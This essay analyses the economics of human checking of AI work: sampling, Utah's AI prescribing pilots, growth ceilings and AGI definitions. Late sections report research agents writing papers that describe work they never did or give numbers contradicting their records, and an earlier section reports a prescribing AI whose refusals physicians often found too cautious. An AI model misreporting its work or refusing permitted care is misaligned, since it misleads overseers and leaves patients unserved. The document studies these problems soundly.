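As the AI improves, the cheapest plan goes from ten checks to two and then to one, so human checks move towards the end of longer chains of work. This happens only if checking the finished report costs less than checking its parts separately. If the final check cost 20, as much as ten separate checks, checking only at the end would never be cheaper, however reliable the AI became.

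Starting again from the beginning is also wasteful if someone can find the mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models a user who sees that something is wrong, inspects the steps one by one until they reach the first error, corrects it, and has the AI redo the rest. A program works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that take the least of the user's time. Suppose the sales report's checker inspects steps at a cost of 2 each and the AI resumes from the first faulty one. At 90 percent success, the cost of checking only the end falls from 52 to 42, which is still more than the cost of checking every step.

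Cheap automatic checks along the way help more. Suppose a test costs 0.1 per step and catches half of the AI's mistakes, and the AI repeats any step that fails it. If a person then checks only the end, the total cost for the person and the AI is about 34 at 90 percent success, almost the same as when a person checks all ten steps. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), a survey of AI systems that analyse data, describes tools that work this way. One of them, Reward-SQL, scores each step of the AI's reasoning as the AI writes a database query, before an early mistake can spread to the answer.

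A final check may also miss mistakes that were easy to see earlier. In a small user study, *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people judged whether an AI agent had done a job correctly. When they looked only at the final output, they reached the right verdict in one of ten reviews, compared with four of eight when they also looked at the agent's steps. The difference could be due to chance, but one planted problem, a missing link between two steps, was hard to see in the output and visible in the steps. If a step sends a payment or deletes a file, the check has to come before that step.

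### Why neighbouring steps go to AI together

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build an economic theory on the saving from fewer checks. They use the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. The data scientist could ask an AI for the report and let it fetch and analyse the data as part of the same request. The researchers call this run of three steps an *AI chain*. A person checks only the last step, so the expected human time is

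t/(q₁ × q₂ × q₃),

where t is the time needed to instruct the AI and check the report once, and the three q's are the AI's success rates at the three steps.

An AI chain can include a step that a person does better. Suppose t is ten minutes for any request, whether it covers one step or several. The data scientist can fetch the data by hand in nine minutes. The AI fetches it correctly 90 percent of the time, so delegating it would take about 11 minutes on average (10/0.9). Considered separately, the step should stay with the data scientist.

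Suppose the AI already does the analysis and the report, succeeding at each 95 percent of the time. As a chain, these two steps take about 11 minutes of human time, and fetching the data by hand brings the total to 20. If the AI fetches the data too, the total is 12 minutes. The extra step makes the chain fail slightly more often but needs no separate check.

The order of the steps therefore matters, as well as how many the AI can do. In one of the paper's examples, every step takes 5 units of time by hand and 1 to delegate. Half of the steps are easy, and the AI always succeeds at them. The other half are hard, and it succeeds at them 10 percent of the time. For a ten-step job, the best plan takes 30 units if easy and hard steps alternate, because a person has to check each easy step separately. If the five easy steps come first, one check covers them all and the job takes 26 units. Demirer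 and colleagues expect AI to help more with lectures, where a teacher can delegate most of the preparation at once, than with tutoring, where similar work comes in small pieces between exchanges with the student.

The theory relies on the strong assumption that a report takes no longer to check when the AI has also fetched the data. That may be true if wrong data would make the report look odd, but not if the mistake is as well hidden as the shop's miscounted refunds. In the example above, the data scientist should go back to fetching the data by hand if including it adds more than about six minutes to each check.

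### Gains that come in jumps

As AI improves, a firm's costs fall gradually while it keeps the same division of work. Once a longer chain becomes cheaper, costs fall much faster. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with two steps. One is short, needs a highly paid worker and is hard for AI, and the other is long, needs less skill and is easy for AI. The AI's quality, α, is its success rate on the easy step, and its success rate on the hard step is α⁶.

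| AI quality (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Two people, no AI | 18 |
| 0.5 | AI does the easy step | 14 |
| 0.77 | AI does the easy step, or both steps | About 12.5 |
| 0.9 | AI does both steps, with one check | 4.2 |
| 1 | AI does both steps, with one check | 2 |

Raising α from 0.25 to 0.77 saves 5.5, and raising it from 0.77 to 0.9 saves more than 8. A firm that extrapolated from its early savings would greatly underestimate the later ones.

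Much of this jump comes from wages. The model assumes that the person checking the chain needs only the skills for its last step, so the firm no longer pays for the expert. If the checker needed both sets of skills, the jump would still happen, but it would be smaller and come later, at a quality of about 0.92. The cost in that case could never fall below 7.

### What the data on occupations can show

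To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues used a US government list of about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations. They used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to identify which of these tasks people use AI for, and had GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order.

The results fit three predictions. AI tasks came in longer runs than they did when the researchers shuffled the order at random. In occupations with similar shares of tasks suited to AI, people used AI for fewer tasks if the suitable ones were scattered, although this result was significant only under a broad definition of "suitable". People were also 12 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they had used it for the previous one. The difference was about 5 points when the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations.

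This is weak evidence about checking. The average run was 1.45 tasks long, so most runs were a single task. Neighbouring tasks are also often similar, which could explain much of the clustering, and the researchers don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Most importantly, the data don't record when anyone checked the AI's work. They show that people use AI for adjacent tasks, as the theory predicts, but not that people do this to reduce checking.

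### Checking a sample

A firm with many similar outputs can also save on checks by examining only some of them. Suppose an AI processes 100,000 invoices and a clerk needs five minutes to check one. Checking them all would take more than 8,000 hours. If the clerk checks n invoices chosen at random, and a share e of all the invoices is wrong, the chance of finding no errors is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1 percent, this chance falls below 5 percent at 299 invoices. Checking that many takes the clerk 25 hours, and if they are all correct, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the error rate the firm wants to rule out, which gives about 30 for 10 percent and 3,000 for 0.1 percent. The sample size hardly depends on the total number of invoices, so a million invoices would not need a larger sample.

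One error in the sample raises the number of invoices needed for the same conclusion from 299 to 473. An AI's error rate therefore has to be well below the limit for it to pass easily. If its true error rate is 0.5 percent, there is only a 22 percent chance that all 299 invoices are correct.

The calculation also assumes that the clerk notices every error. An inattentive clerk who catches only half of them would need to check about 600 invoices. The result applies only to the system that produced the sample, so the firm should restart the count when it changes the model or introduces a different kind of invoice.

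### Why a sample can't stop a catastrophe

An error rate below 1 percent still allows almost 1,000 wrong invoices in 100,000. If the mistakes are all small, the firm may be able to absorb the cost. But suppose one of the 100,000 invoices would send $10 million to a fraudster. A random sample of 299 has a 0.3 percent chance of including it, and even a sample of 10,000 would miss it nine times in ten.

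That payment makes the average loss $100 per invoice, so if a check costs $10, the firm should check every invoice before paying. In general, if nothing distinguishes one item from another, each check has the same expected benefit, so the firm should check either all of them or none. Random sampling is useful for measuring how often the AI is wrong, which helps the firm decide whether to keep using it. To prevent a rare disaster, the firm has to check every action that could cause one or block the AI from taking such actions, for example by capping the payments it can make.

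*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes combining these methods in three levels of checking for AI research. Automatic checks would cover consistency, format and basic statistics. People would inspect random samples and anything flagged as unusual, and would review high-stakes claims in full. Agents with a long record of verified work in a field would get lighter oversight there. This would direct human effort to where mistakes matter most, if people can recognise high-stakes claims in advance.

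### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The company describes the stages in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a person.

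The number of routine reviews per patient therefore falls from two to one and then to a tenth. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Meeting these targets rules out only fairly common problems. If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, by the same calculation as for the invoices. After 600 patients without serious harm, it could be as high as 0.5 percent. With agreement in 95 of 100 cases, the true disagreement rate could still be about 10 percent. In the last stage, the sample has a 90 percent chance of missing a mistake that affects a single patient and causes no noticeable side effect.

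The pilot's main protection against disaster is its narrow scope. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, it covers mild to moderate acne, and a clinician takes over if a patient needs anything other than a topical treatment. The company says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The same schedule of checks would be much harder to defend if one wrong prescription could kill a patient.

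Utah set stricter targets for a pilot in which an AI from the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to review the first 250 requests before they reach the pharmacy and to agree with the AI on more than 98 percent of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after they reach the pharmacy, where the required agreement is more than 99 percent, and then review random samples each month. The AI can't change doses or renew controlled substances, and it must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects warning signs such as suicidal thoughts.

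An older pilot suggests such targets may be hard to meet. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months of a programme that renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended. A second physician reviewed the others, which brought the share approved by at least one physician to 97 percent. Both figures fall short of Legion's first target. The AI also declined to renew in 28 percent of cases, and physicians considered 31 percent of those refusals too cautious.

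The gap between 91 and 97 percent shows that physicians also disagree with each other, so a disagreement with the AI isn't always an AI error. A target for agreement depends partly on who does the checking. The reviewers in this pilot were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since begun an independent review.

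## How far output can grow while people still check

In the first stage of Utah's acne pilot, the AI can't treat more patients than physicians have time to review. A similar limit would apply to an economy in which people checked all AI work.

### The ceiling

Suppose AI attempts are free and checking one output takes a share c of the labour that the task used to take. If the AI succeeds with probability p, each usable output needs 1/p checks on average, and so takes c/p of the old labour. Output per worker can therefore rise at most

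p/c

times. For example, a translator who used to translate one document a day could check ten a day if c is 10 percent. If the AI gets 90 percent of them right, the translator can approve nine a day.

| AI's success rate | Gain if checking takes 10% of the old labour | Gain if checking takes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5× | 50× |
| 90% | 9× | 90× |
| 99% | 9.9× | 99× |

Raising the success rate from 90 to 99 percent adds a tenth to output, while cutting the checking share, c, from 10 to 1 percent multiplies output by ten. Once an AI is right 90 percent of the time, perfect accuracy would raise the ceiling on output by only 11 percent, so growth beyond that has to come from lowering c.

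A better AI could even raise c, the checking share. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that highly accurate output may take more work to verify because people tend to miss rare errors. It also cites work by Bastani and Cachon, who find that employers have to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as AI gets more accurate. If a rise in the success rate from 90 to 99 percent raised the checking share from 10 to 12 percent, the ceiling would fall from 9 to 8.25.

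The formula also leaves out the time people spend telling the AI what they want. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) includes this time in a model where the human effort of instructing, checking and correcting grows in proportion to the size of the job. In one simulation, a person who has to specify every decision spends 1.05 units of effort on each, including 0.05 on checking. If the AI correctly infers 99 percent of what the person wants, the total falls to 0.06, so the same effort covers 17.5 times as many decisions. Checking still takes 0.05 of that, so an AI that inferred everything correctly would raise the gain only to 21 times.

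Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows almost directly from the assumptions. Software tests and formal proofs can remove it for checking, but the person would still have to specify the decisions the AI can't infer.

### Weak links

The ceiling described so far applies to one kind of work. Most products need many kinds, and economists call the ones that hold back the rest "weak links".

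The idea owes much to *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the qualities of the tasks multiply. If ten workers each preserve 95 percent of a product's value, the product keeps about 60 percent of it. If nine are perfect and the tenth preserves half, the product loses half its value. Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good one.

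Easy checking weakens that assumption for AI, because many mediocre attempts and an accurate check can replace one excellent attempt. The assumption holds better for the checker, since an error the checker misses goes into the product no matter how many attempts came before. Kremer also shows that when work passes through stages, the people who make the fewest mistakes end up in the later stages, where a mistake spoils more finished work. His example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands. By the same logic, firms would want their most careful people to do the final checks on AI work.

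Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the idea of weak links to the whole economy. They assume an elasticity of substitution below one between tasks, so plenty of one task can only partly make up for a shortage of another. When machines take over a task, its price falls, but people don't buy enough more of it to maintain its share of spending. A larger share of spending then goes to work that still needs people, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth stays steady, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income while doing an ever smaller share of the tasks. Growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", and human checking could easily fit that description.

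Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of 0.3. Suppose AI makes an unlimited amount of everything that now accounts for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. With an elasticity of σ, GDP is multiplied by

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. If AI did half of all paid labour, which is about a third of GDP, the gain would be about 19 percent (the paper gives 18). These results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, and the gain from AI doing half of paid labour would be 50 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and 238 percent at 0.75.

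The best evidence for a low elasticity comes from computers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide what to calculate. Jones and Tonetti add that the share of American business income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent since 2000, because prices fell faster than use grew. This evidence is about machines in general, though. The elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software is more relevant to AI and checking.

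### What happens when workers move

The 19 percent gain assumes that everyone stays in their old job. A lawyer whose drafting the AI has taken over would do the same amount of checking as before and nothing else. An equation in Jones and Tonetti's appendix covers the case where workers move to the tasks that remain. The table applies both equations to an economy in which people once did everything and spent a tenth of their labour on checking. AI now does everything except the checking, for free.

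| Elasticity between AI work and checking | Gain if workers don't move | Gain if they all move to checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10× |
| 0.3 | 2.7× | 27× |
| 0.5 | 10× | 100× |

Moving people to checking multiplies output by ten at every elasticity. At an elasticity of zero, this tenfold increase is the p/c ceiling for an AI that is always right.

The larger gains in the other rows come with less checking per unit of output. At an elasticity of 0.3, output grows 27-fold but checking grows only tenfold, so each unit of output gets about 37 percent as much checking as before. A rule that every output must have a full check would prevent this. Such a rule fixes the ratio of checking to AI work, which makes the elasticity zero by definition, regardless of what economists measure in firms that are free to check less.

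### Growth models that limit human work

Catalini and colleagues include checking in their growth model. Output depends on human judgment and measurable work. Human judgment includes any checking that can't be reduced to a measurable test. Measurable work is the sum of human hours and the share of AI labour that people can afford to verify.

They assume an elasticity of substitution of one between human judgment and measurable work, which makes the function much less restrictive than their warnings about checking suggest. If the two have equal weight, a thousandfold increase in measurable work multiplies effective labour by about 32, even if nobody does any more checking. Effective labour has no ceiling, because an hour of human judgment can support ever more AI work, with diminishing returns. That would be impossible if each output needed its own ten-minute check, since an hour would cover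 only six outputs.

The share of AI work that people can afford to verify limits how far useful output can grow. If AI labour grows tenfold while that share falls from 50 to 5 percent, useful output doesn't grow at all. Catalini and colleagues warn that the unverified work would still use up resources and could appear in economic statistics. They call the result a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises but people benefit less and less from it. GDP growth would then be poor evidence that checking had kept up.

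Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which some tasks always need people. In the long run, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. They don't model checking, but a permanent rule that people check everything would create such a task. Once AI did the rest, growth would depend on how quickly people got better at checking.

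The slowdown could be a long way off. If AI follows past patterns of automation, growth in their simulations reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In updated simulations that Jones showed in a May 2026 talk, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040.

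*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. Some critics accept that weak links exist but doubt that people will be among them for long. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts that after 2030 weak links will mostly be things like energy. This may be right if firms can drop human checks that become a nuisance, but it can't be right if the checks are compulsory.

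### Why checked AI could still change a great deal

Tenfold growth in output per worker would be enormous by historical standards. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, cars, antibiotics and the internet. At that rate, a tenfold rise takes 116 years. Achieving it in 30 years would require 8 percent annual growth.

People may also find plenty to do in the work that remains. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will spend their days on the other 10 percent and get far more done. Gans examines when this would happen in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. Lawyers who no longer review routine documents could give more attention to strategy, which would make the service better as well as cheaper. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) find in *O-Ring Automation* that partial automation can raise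 workers' income because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

Gans warns that the job may shrink instead if customers don't want much more of what it produces. If contracts take a tenth of the labour they used to and clients order twice as many, the work needs only a fifth of the lawyers. The economy gains from the others only if they find something useful to do elsewhere, and they may not be qualified to check other kinds of work.

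Buyers would also shift towards work that is easy to check, because it would be cheaper. Suppose a standard report and a custom one each take an hour to write by hand, and checking an AI's version takes 2 percent of that time for the standard report and 20 percent for the custom one. If clients keep buying equal numbers of each, output per worker rises about ninefold, and checking custom reports takes up 91 percent of the labour. If the price difference persuades clients to buy nine standard reports for every custom one, output per worker rises about 26-fold. The elasticity of substitution between the two products measures how far clients would switch. Firms could also make custom reports quicker to check, for example by linking each figure to its source.

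The ceiling limits the number of outputs, not their value. A reviewer might need as long to check the evidence for a minor new drug as for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. If AI produces better ideas as well as more of them, the value of checked work can grow faster than p/c. Much of that value may not appear in GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises the published version of Jones's essay, suggests that gains in health could matter more to people than the effect on growth.

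### How large a change fits with universal checking

A tenfold gain in some occupations produces a much smaller gain across the economy. The table assumes that AI work needs human checks, that the rest of the work takes as much labour as before, that people buy everything in the same proportions as now, and that workers can move freely.

| Share of all labour that AI can replace with checking | Economy-wide gain if c/p is 10% | Gain if c/p is 1% |
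|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× |
| 100% | 10× | 100× |

Cheaper checks make little difference until AI can do nearly all work. If it can do half, even free and instant checks would only double output. That doubling would still equal 35 years of growth at the historical rate, and it could happen with a person checking everything.

Larger gains require much faster checks than people manage today in most professional work. In GDPval, review took 27 percent as long as doing the task, which would limit the gain to 3.7 times even if AI could do every job. A tenfold gain would require checks that take 10 percent as long in almost every occupation. A hundredfold gain would require checks that take 1 percent as long, which is realistic for a theorem whose statement takes nine lines but hard to imagine for a court filing that cites 30 cases.

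More output also means more mistakes unless checking becomes more accurate. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate, but still makes 50 percent more harmful approvals. With ten times the output, the share of errors that get through would have to fall by 90 percent to keep their number the same.

Universal checking is hardest to reconcile with rapid growth that continues for decades. Suppose output per worker grows by 30 percent a year, and checking takes 10 percent of the labour the work once required. Output per worker would reach its ceiling of ten times the old level in about nine years, and that share would then have to halve every 2.6 years for growth to continue at the same pace. A reviewer checking what was once a 40-hour week of work would have four hours when output reached the ceiling, 17 minutes ten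 years later and 76 seconds ten years after that.

Nobody could examine a week's work in 76 seconds without relying on a machine to do most of the checking. People could read only the statement of what a proof checker had verified, or they could examine random samples, whose size hardly needs to grow with total output. Either method would let output grow far beyond the ceiling. With sampling, however, most of the AI's work would go into use without anyone approving it, so the AI would be doing that work autonomously.

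## Autonomous workers or checked assistants in definitions of AGI

Many forecasts concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. If AI drafts every contract and a lawyer approves each one, some definitions of AGI and related milestones would count this as success and others wouldn't.

### What the definitions say about human help

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not give a new definition.

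*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task" better than human workers. The definition also includes a clause about cost. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so machines that could work unaided would count even if people still checked them.

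Small differences in wording can change the forecast by decades. The respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would reach this point by 2047, but they put the same chance of every occupation being fully automatable at 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though the questions are nearly the same because occupations consist of tasks.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the "drop-in remote worker" as a milestone in his 2024 essays. The term describes an AI that a company could onboard like a new employee and that could work alone for weeks on a large project.

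The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the top AI company "would rather fire its human software engineers" than write code without it. When the group plots its AGI forecasts, it uses a broader definition, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Other definitions are based on AI's effects. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a more inclusive term than AGI that could cover AI lacking many human abilities. His post also gives a more detailed definition, parts of which depend on what AI could do unaided.

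OpenAI has also set a milestone that allows human help. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks "under human direction". Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days.

### An economy where people approve everything

In a hypothetical economy, half of all labour used to be office work. AI now does nine tenths of that work, including research and programming. People do the other tenth, which consists of instructing the AI and approving every result. The AI gets one result in ten wrong, and people catch errors that it can't find itself. Robots haven't improved, so nurses and builders work as before.

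| Milestone | What it says about human help | Reached? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern | "Under human direction" | Yes | People direct the AI and approve its work |
| Transformative AI | Nothing in the short definition | Probably | AI does 45 percent of all labour |
| Automated Coder | The company would sooner lose its engineers than its AI | Unclear | It depends on the harm from unchecked errors |
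| OpenAI's AGI | "Highly autonomous" | Unclear | "Autonomous" has two possible meanings |
| Drop-in remote worker | Works alone for weeks | Unclear | It depends on how much the AI does between checks |
| AI Futures Project's AGI | Nothing | No | People are still better at finding some errors |
| High-level machine intelligence | "Unaided machines" | No | Machines can't do every task, with or without help |

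Whether AI counts as transformative depends on the size of the change it causes, not on whether a person approved each result. If the freed workers found equally productive jobs, output per worker would rise about 1.8 times, or roughly 30 years of growth at the historical rate. Someone who cares most about how people spend their working lives might compare that to the industrial revolution, while someone who looks only at output might not. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it.

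In the Charter, "autonomous" could describe how the AI works or how people use what it produces. An AI that spends a week on a report and then submits it for approval works autonomously, but people check the report before using it. OpenAI's plans don't make clear which meaning it intends, because the "automated AI researcher" it hopes to build by March 2028 would also work under human supervision. The word "most" is also a problem, because office work was exactly half of all labour in this economy.

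Defining AGI as a remote worker raises a similar question, because companies review their human employees' work too. An AI that works alone for weeks before a manager approves the finished project probably meets the definition, but one whose work a person approves a paragraph at a time doesn't. Kwa's note for METR describes the same ambiguity in time horizons. An AI with a three-year horizon might match a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works completely independently. METR can't tell which, because none of its tasks involve going back and forth with a person.

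A company can reach the Automated Coder milestone while its engineers still check all of the AI's work. Suppose the engineers can write one good change a day by themselves, worth $1,000. With AI, they check ten changes a day, discard the wrong one and use the other nine, which are worth $9,000. Without the engineers, the AI would still produce nine good changes, but the wrong one would go into use too. If that error costs $5,000, the AI alone is worth $4,000 a day. Ignoring wages, the company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, so it has reached the milestone. But it does best with both, so it keeps its engineers and they go on checking every change.

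If the error costs more than $8,000, the company would rather lose the AI. So the answer depends on the harm from an error as well as on the AI's ability. The AI Futures Project also describes the milestone as the point when "AIs alone can do the full spectrum of tasks". By that wording, the company hasn't reached the milestone however much an error costs, because the AI can't do the engineers' checking.

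### Would requiring autonomy date the change too late?

A forecaster whose definition of AGI requires unaided machines would say it had not arrived even after AI had taken over 45 percent of this economy's labour. Some survey questions make such an outcome hard to report. *Introducing LEAP*, which describes a panel of experts who forecast AI, gives a slow-progress scenario in which AI is "a useful assisting technology" but isn't transformative, and a rapid one in which AI "independently develops new cures for cancer". An expert who expects AI to transform the economy by assisting people would find neither scenario accurate.

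In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) object to autonomy more broadly. They argue that the dominant vision of AI treats intelligence "as autonomous rather than social and relational", which leads developers to pursue artificial measures of how well machines replace people instead of making people more capable together. Their objection is about what developers should build, so it would apply even if autonomous AI and the economic change arrived at the same time.

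The best reply is that the two dates may be close together. The AI Futures Project measures "coding uplift", which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2 in mid-2026, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. After t months, uplift would be

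1 + 2^(t/5).

This reaches 10 after about 16 months and 20 after about 21 months. Someone who ignored the tenfold speedup and waited for the Automated Coder would be five months late, which is much less than the uncertainty in most forecasts.

These estimates are rough. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 a plausible lower bound for uplift in 2026, while an Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. If the doubling time were a year, the delay would be 13 months. The formula also assumes that people can keep spending less time on each change. At an uplift of 20, everything the engineers do, including instructing and checking, takes at most 5 percent of the time the work used to take. If checking alone still took 10 percent, uplift could never pass 10. A forecaster who relied on this measure might then never conclude that the Automated Coder had arrived, even though engineers had been working nearly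 ten times as fast for years.

If a definition of AGI requires autonomy, the date it gives for the change therefore depends largely on whether the effort of checking keeps falling. Brendan, another of the group's forecasters, thinks the uplift trend could slow if "epistemics and alignment" became the bottleneck. This could happen, for example, if engineers still have to check the AI's work because they can't trust its reports or its aims.

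### What people's approval may hold back

The simplest argument for requiring autonomy is that compulsory checks limit output. When attempts are free, the limit is p/c times the old level. A forecaster who wants to know when growth could go far beyond that has reason to ask when people can safely stop approving each result. Supporters of checked AI can reply that tests, proofs and random samples raise the limit, though by relying on samples they partly concede the point, because some results then go unchecked.

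The argument may matter most for AI research. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which could then do the next round of research faster. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that AI research done by AI will determine the pace of progress within a few years. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's claim that its agents already do three days' work for every day its human researchers do.

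Suppose a round of research takes ten weeks, and people spend one of those weeks choosing the question and judging the results. If AI did everything else instantly, research would go ten times faster. To go faster still, people would have to judge more quickly or let the AI judge for itself. So AI research could speed up greatly with people still approving each project, but it couldn't sustain itself without them.

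Current agents seem much better at engineering than at judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 in model fees and computing power for experiments. They completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both submissions, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

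Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for model fees unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. An accurate check was not enough, because the agents couldn't make good use of the criticism.

The human authors knew that an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two failures are also weak evidence about whether the agents are worth using. Reviewing took the experts days, while the original research took months. If the review takes 3 working days and the research 60, the agents break even at a 5 percent success rate, ignoring computing costs. An AI with that success rate would fail twice in a row 90 percent of the time.

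*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) provides stronger evidence from a larger test. Nine frontier agents each wrote 15 scientific papers that followed up on earlier research. Scientists at American national laboratories supplied the directions and the conditions a good paper had to meet. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. If each paper had an independent 5 percent chance of meeting them all, that result would occur about once in 1,000 tests. The agents may have failed for shared reasons, which would make the result less unlikely, but their success rate on work like this is probably below 5 percent.

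Of the 135 papers, 114 also failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. This means more work for a reviewer, who has to compare the paper with the records. It would also be dangerous in a self-sustaining research programme, where other agents might build on the false results.

More recent evidence is somewhat more favourable to AI. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. So a person could choose the question and leave the design to the AI. This supports the case for checked assistants, but it also means an autonomy clause would mark a real difference in what AI can do.

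Risk is another reason to track autonomy. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called AI an "alien mind" and said he hopes for a slowdown. A person who approves each action has at least a chance to stop a harmful one, and regulators may want to know when companies remove that protection. But approval may protect very little, since Anthropic's hired testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. If a safety rule applied only when nobody approved the AI's actions, a company could avoid it by paying someone to click "approve". The rule would work better if it specified how many errors the approver has to catch.

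### Open-ended work and slow organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that capability milestones of either kind would be a good guide to when AI will transform society. They expect that transformation, and they expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. In their view, people should then ask how to make trials faster instead of treating the delay as fixed.

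If they are right, autonomous AI could arrive long before the economic change. An autonomy clause would then give too early a date, whereas the usual complaint is that it gives one too late. A milestone based on what AI could do with cheap checks would also come too early. Evidence from software supports them so far, since AI increased the amount of code much more than the number of releases. They say many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles. That may happen, but current data on firms can't show whether it will.

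Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Such a gap would slow both checked assistants and autonomous workers, because open-ended work is also hard to check. Their main evidence is the study of two rejected papers, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped to write. Welleck's results and a test by the research group Epoch AI also suggest such a gap. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that agents trying to invent a training technique achieved at most 15 percent of the improvement produced by a technique that people had devised.

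All three studies show that AI is weak at open-ended research, but none measures whether the gap is growing. The AI Futures Project cites early results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, or judging which experiments are worth doing. Those results came from verifiable tasks, so they don't show that the gap is closing either.

### Stating how much checking is allowed

Some forecasters, such as METR in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), already predict how much work AI will automate rather than whether it will work autonomously. But a percentage alone doesn't show whether the remaining 1 percent consists of people approving everything else.

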